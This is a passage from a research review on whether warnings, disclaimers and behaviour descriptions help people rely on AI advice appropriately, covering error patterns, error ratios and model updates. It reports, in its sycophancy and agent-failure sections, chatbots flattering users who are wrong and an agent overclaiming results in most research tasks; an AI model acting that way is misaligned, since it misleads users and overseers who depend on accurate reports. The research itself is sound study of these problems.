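The sceptical instruction made almost no difference to how people used the advice. Those who received it gave the same answer as the AI 44% of the time when the AI was wrong and 85% when it was right, compared with 46% and 86% for the other group. If every disagreement counts as an override, discrimination (d′) was 1.19 with the sceptical instruction and 1.17 without it.

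Peters and Scharlau used d′ differently, to measure how well people classified the images. On average, advice improved this score by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other, with overlapping margins of error. The clearest difference was that sceptical participants gained less from correct advice. They also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Only one of the four experiments, with shapes in the laboratory, favoured the instruction. Peters and Scharlau conclude in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance. That is a strong claim for such a small overall difference, but the results show no sign of the benefit they expected.

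This may be because the participants were generally less accurate than the AI. Without advice, their average d′ was 0.95, equivalent to about 68% accuracy for someone with no bias toward either answer, while the AI's advice was right about 80% of the time over the whole session. Telling people to trust their intuition therefore directed them to the less accurate source, except in the blocks where the AI's advice was least accurate. Both groups had also read that the AI could make errors, so the study compared a stronger general warning with a weaker one.

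Participants' reported trust in the AI fell and their distrust rose during the blocks in which its accuracy dropped to 60% and 45%. Neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved, but by the end of the experiment the advice helped participants' performance about as much as before.

### Disclaimers repeated in every reply

The participants in those experiments read the instruction only at the start. Peters and Scharlau suggest that a continuous reminder might work better, and point to a classroom experiment in which one seemed to help. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes that experiment, which involved 199 students on a university databases course. The students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answers with a tutor based on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. For some students, the tutor ended each reply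 with a reminder to check its accuracy.

The tutor often gave poor explanations, and after using it, students scored an average of 0.10 lower out of 1 but felt more confident. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the disclaimers and by 0.14 among the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Students who saw the disclaimers also changed their answers slightly less often, an average of 1.04 times against 1.26, though this could well be due to chance (p = 0.19). They wrote somewhat longer messages to the tutor, perhaps because they were explaining the problem more carefully.

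Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers as an easy way to reduce overreliance. However, the tutor's advice on this question was mostly unhelpful, so students who became more reluctant to follow any advice would have done better even if they were no better at recognising mistakes. The experiment cannot show whether the disclaimer would also have put them off good advice. A later experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), which Blanchard and colleagues describe, examined this more directly by giving 400 people a language model's advice on logic and estimation problems. A persistent disclaimer and two other measures reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but generally did not make people better at relying on the model when they should. Some participants became more confident after bad decisions about whether to rely on it.

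The students in the classroom experiment asked for more specific help. They suggested citations, a confidence figure for each answer and a record of mistakes that other people had found. Some wanted a guarantee that the tutor was reliable, so that they would not be responsible for any errors.

### Warnings about flattery

Chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them even when the users are wrong, a fault called sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a label could protect people from it. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and instructed it to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

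One group saw no banner, while the others saw one above the chat throughout. The mildest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings reduced trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's interest in using it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither had a statistically significant effect on how strongly people believed they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

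The contrast between opinion and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.11 by which they reduced perceived objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance to rule out a benefit only if the margin of error excluded an improvement of 0.15. For this belief, the margins extended to 0.19 and 0.20, so they could not rule out a benefit. The evidence against a benefit is firmer for repairing the relationship, where the most detailed label had an estimated effect of almost zero and the margin excluded any benefit above 0.09. Overall, the labels had small effects on opinions and possibly even smaller ones on people's judgements of their own conduct.

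Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the labels did not change those feelings. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that they are being flattered themselves. A simpler problem is that users cannot check the label's condition, "even when you are wrong", and the label suggests no alternative, such as asking a friend who knows both people.

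Careful reasoning may not make up for the information a general warning leaves out. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how sycophantic it is, and sycophancy still makes the user's false beliefs worse. The user is idealised, but the result suggests that a general warning can fail even if people read it, believe it and reason perfectly.

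### When a general warning helped

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of general warnings. In three experiments, participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether most of the cells in pictures of tissue were dark or light. After some practice, they classified 60 samples with an AI system's recommendations and then 25 without them. The simulated AI was wrong about every sample with a narrow majority and right about all the others. Ten of the 60 samples had a narrow majority, so its error rate was 17%.

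The first experiment, with 175 students, compared the statement "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" with "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct". The second, with 198 people online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. The third used the same warning with 243 people and added a group who never received AI advice. The table shows the share of mistakes people made on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong.

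| Experiment | Group | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group without accuracy information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising error rates rather than accuracy rates, but the evidence for preferring one wording is weak because the two groups that received these figures did not differ significantly.

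The second experiment gives clearer support for warnings. People who read the general warning made significantly fewer errors than the others on samples where the AI was wrong, and about as many where it was right. This means they got better at telling wrong advice from right advice, rather than just rejecting more advice overall. The experiments on bail and image classification did not show this improvement.

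The third experiment largely failed to repeat this result while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, the warned group made fewer errors than the unwarned group, but that difference was not significant either. The researchers infer that the warning gave some protection because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. This is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two groups would be.

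Even so, the second and third experiments together are consistent with a modest benefit from the warning. In a rough pooling of their results, error rates were about nine percentage points lower with the warning while the AI was on (margin of error about seven points) and about 12 points lower after it was turned off (margin about six). But in the third experiment, warned participants with AI advice still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who never received AI advice.

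### Possible reasons for the difference

The content of this warning does not explain why it worked better than most. It was no more specific than the notice that failed to influence the medical students, and much less detailed than the Wisconsin cautions. Including an error rate doesn't seem to determine whether a warning works either, since the bail experiment found no benefit from adding that the machine's accuracy was low. In the first medical experiment, the group without accuracy information later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, closer to the truth than either informed group, yet followed its wrong advice most often.

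Timing is no better an explanation. Vicente and Matute showed their warning once, before the task, much as Peters and Scharlau did with their unsuccessful instruction. The sycophancy labels stayed on screen throughout the conversation, yet had little or no effect on how people judged their own conduct. Repeating a warning may still help in some settings, but none of these experiments compared showing a warning once with repeating it.

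A more plausible reason is that participants in the medical experiments could see the AI's errors for themselves. People without AI advice misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI always got wrong, so a warning just had to get participants to look carefully. In the bail experiment, looking harder at a case could not reveal whether the defendant would reoffend. The people classifying images had only moderately accurate judgement of their own to rely on, and those discussing a personal conflict had heard only their own side of it.

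The AI's errors in the medical task also followed a simple pattern, so participants could learn during the task where it failed. In the second experiment, 93% of warned participants reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those without a warning. In the third, where the warning had much less effect, the figures were 85% and 81%. This fits the idea that a general warning works by helping people notice mistakes. However, the researchers asked about errors only after the task, and rejecting more of the AI's advice may have made people more aware of its errors.

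None of these experiments varied only the visibility of the errors, so this explanation is untested. Visible errors are also clearly not enough, because they were just as visible in the third medical experiment as in the second. If the explanation is right, a general warning would do little for the doctor using the readmission classifier, because however carefully they look at the patient, they will not see whether the prediction was wrong until the patient returns to hospital or 30 days have passed.

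## How specific should a warning be?

A warning that fits too many cases leads people to reject right answers, and one that fits too few leaves most errors untouched. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures of this trade-off. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall under a failure pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right ones. Let D_w be the cases the model gets wrong, D_c the cases it gets right and G all the cases that fit the pattern. With vertical bars meaning "the number of cases in":

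coverage(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |D_w|

error ratio(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |G ∩ D_c|

If a pattern fits r wrong answers for every right one, its error ratio is r and its error rate is r/(1 + r). A ratio of 0.5 therefore means that one answer in three is wrong, although it is easy to misread as an error rate of 50%. A ratio of 1 means that half the answers are wrong. Deciding whether to override the model involves comparing its error rate, not its error ratio, with the error rate of the alternative.

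### A broad warning and a narrow one

Suppose a model answered 1,000 questions and got 100 wrong. Its developer could warn people about "hard questions" or about "sums with mixed units", such as adding feet to metres.

| | "Hard questions" | "Sums with mixed units" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit | 600 | 60 |
| Wrong answers that fit | 80 | 30 |
| Coverage | 80% | 30% |
| Error ratio | 0.15 | 1 |
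| Error rate | 13% | 50% |
| Error rate for all other answers | 5% | 7% |
| Discrimination (d′) if people override every answer that fits | 0.65 | 1.31 |

The broad warning covers 80% of the errors, but it also applies to 60% of all answers, and picking that many (600) at random would catch about 60 errors. The narrow warning catches 30 errors in 60 answers, where picking at random would catch about six.

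Suppose a person working alone would get 20% of questions wrong, whatever the kind. Overriding the model on every hard question would replace 80 model errors with 120 human ones, raising the total from 100 to 140. Overriding it only on sums with mixed units would replace 30 errors with 12, lowering the total to 82. Following the broad warning reduces errors only if the alternative is wrong less than 13% of the time, while following the narrow one reduces them as long as the alternative is wrong less than half the time.

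The broad warning can still be the better guide to checking. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always finds and corrects an error, while an error that slips through wastes an hour. The total time lost would be 100 hours with no checks and 83 hours if people checked everything. Checking only the sums with mixed units would bring the total to 75 hours, and checking only the hard questions would bring it to 70. But if each check took ten minutes, the total would be 120 hours for checking the hard questions, more than with no checks, and 80 for checking the sums with mixed units. A broad warning is therefore useful mainly when checks are quick, and only if people can tell which questions are hard for the model.

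In one of their methods for finding patterns, Stringham and colleagues score each pattern by multiplying its coverage by its error ratio. "Hard questions" scores 0.12 and "sums with mixed units" scores 0.30, so the narrow warning ranks higher even where the broad one would save more time. No single score can settle the choice unless it accounts for how much effort checks take and how much harm mistakes do.

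### Do such patterns exist?

A short list of warnings can't cover many of a model's errors if they are scattered across hundreds of unrelated kinds of question. Stringham and colleagues looked for clusters of errors using the existing labels in two sets of questions, MMLU and MathCAMPS. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. MathCAMPS has 4,900 school mathematics problems, each linked to one of 49 teaching standards, such as solving linear equations in one variable. The researchers counted a subject or standard as a failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5.

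On MathCAMPS, five standards qualified for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one standard qualified for GPT-4o, from 2024, and it accounted for 11.2% of that model's errors. Three models in Anthropic's Claude 3 family had between four and seven patterns each. On MMLU, GPT-3.5-turbo had two patterns among the health subjects, which accounted for 36.7% of its errors in those subjects. It also had patterns in law, philosophy, physics and chemistry, but none in history or biology.

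All the mathematics subjects in MMLU qualified for GPT-3.5-turbo, so together they covered 100% of its mathematics errors. But the resulting warning would be "do not use this model for mathematics", which cannot help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The researchers left out one MathCAMPS standard with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the comparison. Its error ratio is infinite, since there are no right answers to divide by. A type of problem that a model always gets wrong would be the most valuable one to warn people about, unless the scoring was at fault.

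Usable patterns did exist, but a user of GPT-3.5-turbo would have to remember five of them, and those five left more than 60% of its MathCAMPS errors unexplained. A user of GPT-4o would have to remember only one, but it would leave almost 90% of that model's errors unexplained. Other patterns may exist that do not match the labels, though automatic methods for finding them have had mixed results.

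### Rarer failures in newer models

Those models are long out of date. Analyses of 2026 models still find patterns, but users often couldn't recognise them from the topic of a question. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) compared 18 models on tasks from six tests and grouped the 1,253 tasks that at least one leading model had failed. About 87% of the groups mixed tasks from different tests, such as science questions with school mathematics, partly because Saban grouped tasks mostly by which models failed them and gave little weight to their content. But when Saban grouped the tasks by content alone, 45% of them fitted no group, which suggests that topic labels would miss many of these failures.

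The error patterns of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, often concern how the agent goes about a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that repeating steps, disobeying the task and checking results poorly were among the most frequent failures of every model tested on command-line tasks. A person could spot repeated steps while the agent was running, but could not predict them from the request.

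*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed in 77 of 100 research tasks, an error ratio of 3.3. This finding suggests checking whether each report's results support its conclusions, but it doesn't help a reader choose which reports to check because it applies to research tasks in general.

Some failures are so general that a warning needs no further detail. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games released in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game to find out why they failed. Developers could use that diagnosis, but someone deciding whether to trust either model with such a game needs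 only the score.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tested models on eligibility rules, found the most specific pattern. Models made errors where one exception to a rule led to another, and they most often failed a case involving an exemption for veterans. On 20 deliberately difficult cases, Opus 4.7 failed two, while GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 failed one each. Even on these cases, Opus 4.7's error ratio was 0.11, far below the 0.5 cutoff. With so few cases, its true error rate could be from about 1% to 32%.

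In the paper's first round of tests, no model classified an ineligible applicant as eligible. If that held generally, an official could check only the refusals that involve chained exceptions. A warning can be more precise if it covers the model's answer as well as the type of question. But several of the paper's earlier results did not recur six weeks later with the same prompts and test software, so a warning this specific may soon be out of date.

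The case for overriding also weakens as errors become rarer. Suppose the model in the worked example improves until only 10 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, and sums with mixed units still account for 30% of the errors. Only three of the 60 mixed-unit sums, or 5%, are then wrong. Overriding the model on these sums makes sense only for someone who gets fewer than 5% of them wrong, and checking makes sense only if a mistake would be more than 20 times as bad as the effort of checking. Stringham and colleagues accept that finding the rare failures of accurate models may require a low cutoff. Warnings about such models will then mostly be reasons to check an answer rather than reject it.

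Low error rates are also harder to measure. To estimate a 5% error rate to within two percentage points, a developer needs about 450 sums with mixed units. If these make up 6% of all questions, the developer has to collect about 7,600 answers to get that many, and may have replaced the model by then.

### An experiment with descriptions of AI behaviour

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested whether people decide better when given "behavior descriptions", which state how accurate an AI is on particular kinds of case. The researchers recruited 225 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each one of three tasks: judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, sorting satellite images into ten categories, or sorting bird photographs into ten categories. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw the AI's answers,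 and 25 saw both the answers and the behavior descriptions. The researchers later excluded 16 people, mostly for failing an attention check.

Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It was right about 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. For reviews, the weak groups were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. For satellite images, the AI confused clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses. For birds, it mixed up two species of wren and two of woodpecker.

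The descriptions appeared only beside cases from the weak groups, with wording such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Together, the two groups covered seven of the AI's eight errors and had an error ratio of 2.3, well above what a typical warning could achieve for an accurate model. The screen also marked the weak cases, so participants did not have to recognise them.

On reviews, people working alone were right 56% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People with both the AI and the descriptions did about 14 percentage points better than people working alone (margin of error 6 to 22), but still worse than the AI alone. The improvement came from the ordinary reviews, and the three conditions did not differ significantly on the weak groups.

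Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions of reviews were not actionable enough, because people who knew the AI was probably wrong still did not know whether to override it. But each review was either genuine or fake, so when the AI was right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Anyone who reversed the AI's answer on the marked reviews and accepted it on the others would have scored 87%. The descriptions gave an error rate but no instruction, and "choose the other answer" might have been more useful.

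The bird descriptions were closer to an instruction because they identified two species that the model often confused. People who saw them did about eight points better than those who worked alone (margin 0 to 16), and better than the AI alone. The descriptions helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people without AI, but those who also saw the descriptions did not. There was no significant difference for wrens.

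The satellite descriptions made no significant difference to overall accuracy. People were already right about 90% of the time on their own, and they could correct the AI's mistakes without a warning.

Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions help people correct more of the AI's errors in the groups where it is weak, and rely on it more in the cases without a description, where it is usually right. The evidence for the second effect is suggestive. On ordinary reviews, the AI's answers improved accuracy by about 14 points without descriptions and about 21 with them, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two. Adding descriptions to the AI's answers also did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks. The significant overall gains were in comparison with people who had no AI.

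The design may also have made the descriptions look more helpful than they would be in practice. The researchers told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, when it was right about only 73% of the cases shown. The descriptions corrected this false impression, but only one group saw them.

The descriptions had no significant effect on how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. The labels about sycophancy, by contrast, seemed to change people's opinions of the AI more than their judgements.

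One participant who never saw the bird descriptions noticed that the AI was good at "the main class of birds" but might get the subclass wrong. This pattern covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers, and people could apply it to similar species that the researchers had not tested. It might be a better warning than two separate ones, unless the AI is reliable on most other closely related birds.

### When distrust spreads to other tasks

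A specific warning can do harm if people apply it to cases it does not describe. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) studied whether an AI's errors on one task affect people's use of it on another. Their 611 participants predicted how much water two fictional crops would need, based on sunshine, temperature and wind. They received a tip to focus on wind and ignore temperature for the easy crop, but had to work out for themselves how these factors affected the hard crop's water needs. After studying the AI's past errors on each crop and doing ten practice rounds, they made ten predictions for each crop and decided each time whether to use the AI's prediction instead.

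Some participants had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, the AI was equally good on the easy crop but made systematic errors on the hard one. When the crops' water needs varied slightly at random, those errors reduced people's use of the AI on the easy crop from 46% to 35% of predictions. When random variation was rare but large, use fell from 52% to 41%. This made people less accurate, because their own average error on the easy crop was about three times the AI's.

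In the setting with rare, large variation, the AI's errors on the hard crop did not significantly change people's estimates of its accuracy on the easy crop, but people still used it less on the easy crop. A warning that gives people accurate beliefs about each task may therefore not be enough to stop distrust from spreading.

But distrust did not always spread from one crop to the other. When the AI made errors only on the easy crop, its use on the hard crop did not change significantly in one setting and rose from 71% to 82% in the other. Erlei and colleagues had not expected this. They note that the two tasks were very similar, which may have made it easier to think of the AI's performance on both as one overall ability.

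In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) used less similar tasks. A simulated AI helped 240 people find grammar errors, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90%. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. The researchers treat any such carry-over as irrational, but someone with no experience of an AI on a new task could reasonably learn a little from its performance on the last one. Carry-over is harder to justify in the crop experiment, where people had a separate record of the AI's errors on each task.

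Evidence from a real writing assistant is less certain. In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) asked bilingual writers to produce charity advertisements in English and Spanish with help from a language model that performed better in English. Writers who had started in Spanish used its text generator 10 times for their English advertisements, while those who had started in English used it 28 times. But each group had only 16 writers, and those who started in English used the generator more in both languages, so they may simply have liked it more. In a second experiment, the difference in use had no detectable effect on how much money the advertisements raised.

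The people in these studies saw an AI make errors or used it where it was weaker, so written warnings may have different effects. But a drop in reliance as large as the one in the crop experiment would matter. In the worked example, overriding the model on sums with mixed units prevents 18 errors. If the warning also led people to override 11% of the model's other answers at random, they would introduce about 13 new errors and lose most of the benefit. If they overrode more than about 15% of the other answers, the warning would cause more errors than it prevented.

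People can also apply a favourable description of a model too broadly. In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, participants who were told that a model did well on sociology seem to have assumed it also did well on questions about morality, where it often failed.

Cabrera and colleagues' participants, by contrast, seemed to rely on the AI more in the unmarked cases, possibly because the descriptions appeared only beside the weak cases and participants took their absence as a sign that the AI's answer was safe to accept. A written warning could make this explicit: "This model gets half of all sums with mixed units wrong, so do those yourself. It gets 7% of other questions wrong, which is better than most people do." Biswas and colleagues similarly recommend showing reliability separately for each kind of task, but they did not test whether this keeps distrust from spreading to tasks the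 model does well.

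## Why does it matter whether a model's errors are predictable?

One AI system can be much more useful than another with the same accuracy, because people can work around errors they can predict. Bansal and colleagues study this using the error boundary, which they define as a function that takes a case and the model's answer and returns "true" if the answer is right and "false" if it is wrong. The model's decision boundary instead separates one answer from another, such as "will return to hospital" from "will not return". A doctor who knew the error boundary perfectly would override the model exactly when it was wrong.

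Real doctors have to guess at the boundary from the features they can see and the errors they remember. Their chances depend partly on parsimony, meaning how few conditions it takes to describe the errors. A readmission classifier that errs only on young patients with low blood pressure has a parsimonious boundary. The boundary is less parsimonious if the classifier also errs on old patients with high blood pressure:

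(age = young ∧ blood pressure = low) ∨ (age = old ∧ blood pressure = high)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Each combination in brackets is a conjunction, and each condition inside it is a literal. A warning about this classifier would have to describe two groups of patients instead of one.

Stochasticity is the degree to which the conditions fail to separate wrong answers from right ones. A classifier that is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everyone else has a non-stochastic boundary. If it is right about 10% of those young patients, the boundary is slightly stochastic. Bansal and colleagues give several reasons why a boundary may be stochastic. Developers may accept errors on some borderline cases to keep a model simple. Two patients who look alike to the doctor may have different records, so the classifier treats them differently. The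 outcome may also be partly random, as when a patient has an accident after going home.

The more features there are, the more patterns the doctor has to consider. Three yes-or-no features allow 12 possible patterns made of two conditions, and ten allow 180.

### Learning where an adviser fails

Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas with a game set in a factory. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours moved along an assembly line, and an AI adviser called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Workers recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and computing earned nothing. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so workers could not learn to spot them and could score well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

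If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average when

4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8.

Under these payoffs, a worker can earn more when Marvin's errors are predictable. Suppose Marvin is right about 80 of every 100 objects, and the 20 it gets wrong are the small circles. A worker who knows this accepts the other 80 answers and earns $3.20. If Marvin is equally accurate but its errors follow no pattern, accepting every answer earns 80 × 4 cents and loses 20 × 16 cents, for a total of zero, so the worker may as well ignore Marvin. With patternless errors, Marvin would have to be right about 96 objects in 100 for the worker to earn $3.20 by accepting every answer.

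The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the game. On average, workers came closer to the best possible score as they played. For one worker, Marvin failed on small circles. After a costly mistake, this worker began overriding Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and only settled on overriding it for all small circles after about 45 rounds. People can also generalise too far, for example by overriding Marvin on all small objects.

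Workers scored higher when a single conjunction described Marvin's errors than when two did, and they generally scored lower when objects had more visible features. Adding literals to a single conjunction raised scores, even though the paper defines a boundary with more literals as less parsimonious. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this helped because the errors became more specific. A warning about one narrow group of errors may therefore be easier to convey than a warning about two broader groups, even if the narrow group takes more words to describe.

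Randomness in Marvin's errors harmed workers' choices most when the errors occurred on both sides of the boundary. In the one-sided versions, Marvin was always right about objects outside the pattern and wrong about 70%, 85% or 100% of those inside it. The share of workers who chose correctly rose over time towards 100%. In the two-sided version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it, and the share who chose correctly barely rose from about 50%.

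Some of that difference comes from the payoffs. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's answer earned a guaranteed 4 cents in the one-sided versions but an average of only 1 cent in the two-sided version, because an 85% chance of being right is barely above the 80% threshold. Accepting one wrong answer also lost as much as accepting four right ones earned. Workers may have partly learned the pattern and still found it safer to press "compute". But a worker who knew the pattern could have correctly predicted 85% of the time whether Marvin was right, so there was still a lot to learn.

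Bansal and colleagues also report that in the 70% version, fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin in some rounds when it was right. Their distrust may have been reasonable, because Marvin had only a 30% chance of being right about an object inside the pattern. Rejecting its answer for such an object was the best policy, even though the answer was sometimes right.

The results probably overstate people's ability to learn. To remove careless workers, the researchers discarded everyone in the lowest-scoring quarter, which may have removed some who tried hard and never found the pattern. Players also got immediate feedback, which a doctor predicting readmissions does not get, and had a free alternative that was always right. Nobody received a warning, so the experiment measured how easily people discover a pattern, which may differ from how well they use one described to them.

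*Navigating AI Errors*, a study of human-AI teams from July 2026, notes that researchers have seldom compared different patterns of AI error. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. In one phase, 90 participants had an AI adviser that was right 60% of the time and failed under a particular condition, which they weren't told. Some participants saw the positions of satellites, the weather and the angle of entry before they assessed the landing plan, while others saw only charts of the plan. Those who saw this context were better at working out when the adviser failed and made better decisions. The context would also have helped them judge the landing itself, so the better decisions may not all have come from knowing when the adviser failed.

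### When an update moves the errors

A more accurate model can lower team accuracy, as with the readmission model that went from 95% to 98% accuracy but began to err on elderly patients. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, all 50 of the old model's errors were about a group of 100 young patients with low blood pressure. The doctor knew this and called the discharge nurse about all 100. The nurse was wrong about 15 of them, so team accuracy was 98.5%. The new model makes only 20 errors, all about elderly patients, so the old warning about young patients is now false. If the doctor still follows it, the nurse's 15 errors replace correct answers from the model, and the doctor also accepts the model's 20 wrong answers about the elderly. Team accuracy falls to 96.5%, although the doctor could reach 98% by accepting all of the new model's recommendations.

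Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update backward compatible to the extent that it preserves the right answers people have come to depend on:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In the example, the old model was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, so compatibility is 97.9%. Although high, this is the lowest score possible for a model with only 20 errors. The score needs careful reading when both versions are accurate, because a few new errors can do a lot of harm if they occur in cases people no longer check.

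Developers can train a new model for compatibility with the old one by adding a penalty for new errors. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce a loss L, which measures how wrong its answers are. Compatibility training instead reduces L + λD, where D is the loss on only the cases the old model got right, and λ sets how much extra weight those cases get. Raising λ increases the penalty for new errors relative to errors the old model also made, so the new model's errors tend to fall where the old ones did.

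On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard training did not produce compatible updates, and that the penalty let developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* reports that developers could sometimes make an update more compatible without a significant loss of accuracy. It also describes an experiment on the same game platform as the Marvin study, in which people performed worse when an update after 75 rounds contradicted what they had learned. When compatibility would reduce accuracy too much, Microsoft recommends explaining to users how the model has changed.

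Compatibility protects people's trust in the cases that used to be safe, but a compatible update can still make old warnings wrong. If the new readmission model corrected all 50 errors about young patients and made no new ones, its compatibility would be 100%. A doctor who kept calling the nurse for those patients would introduce 15 errors that the model would not have made. A hospital therefore needs to withdraw outdated warnings as well as issue new ones.

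### How people guess where a chatbot will fail

Chatbot users rarely have a short list of features they can use to work out a model's error boundary. They see a few answers and infer how the model will do on other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such inferences, using questions from 79 tasks. Respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

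For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. When it did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. By that small model's estimates, a wrong answer changed people's expectations about another question 46% of the time and a right answer 32% of the time.

Many of the inferences people drew about what a model could do were reasonable but false. Seeing a model calculate an economic quantity correctly made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, and seeing it answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly made them more confident that it could tell which of two acts was wrong. Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, answered the economics and Hume questions correctly but got the arithmetic and moral judgment questions wrong.

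Such inferences can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly limits the weaker model to arithmetic but assumes that the stronger one can do all mathematics. With 100 questions of each kind and Marvin's payoffs, the user earns $4 with the weaker model. The stronger model gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, which leaves the user with a net loss of $8.

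The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, scoring each on how well people's estimated expectations matched its answers. GPT-4 scored best (0.569 out of 1) when a wrong answer was no worse than a missed right one, but worst (0.379) when mistakes were so serious that a user should want 99% confidence before relying on a model. However, the best score at that level, from a much smaller model, was only 0.392, and the researchers used just 500 sampled pairs of questions. The result fits the idea that people become overconfident in impressive models, but it is not strong evidence that these models do more harm.

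People can draw false inferences about an AI when they assume it finds the same things difficult as they do. In laboratory experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI*, 2024) found that people treat an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans, or its success on a hard one, as especially informative about its overall ability. Because a system that fails an easy task may still do well overall, this distorted their expectations and could lead them to use an AI too much or too little.

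A later experiment found no clear effect of this kind on what people were willing to pay to use an AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it produced the right diagram. A random price determined whether they got to use it, so they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

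People who had seen more errors bid less, averaging $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 for error rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a small difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.161). Easy-task errors did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, these errors also lowered bids after five errors, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. People may judge a system more harshly for failing at something easy without changing how much they use it.

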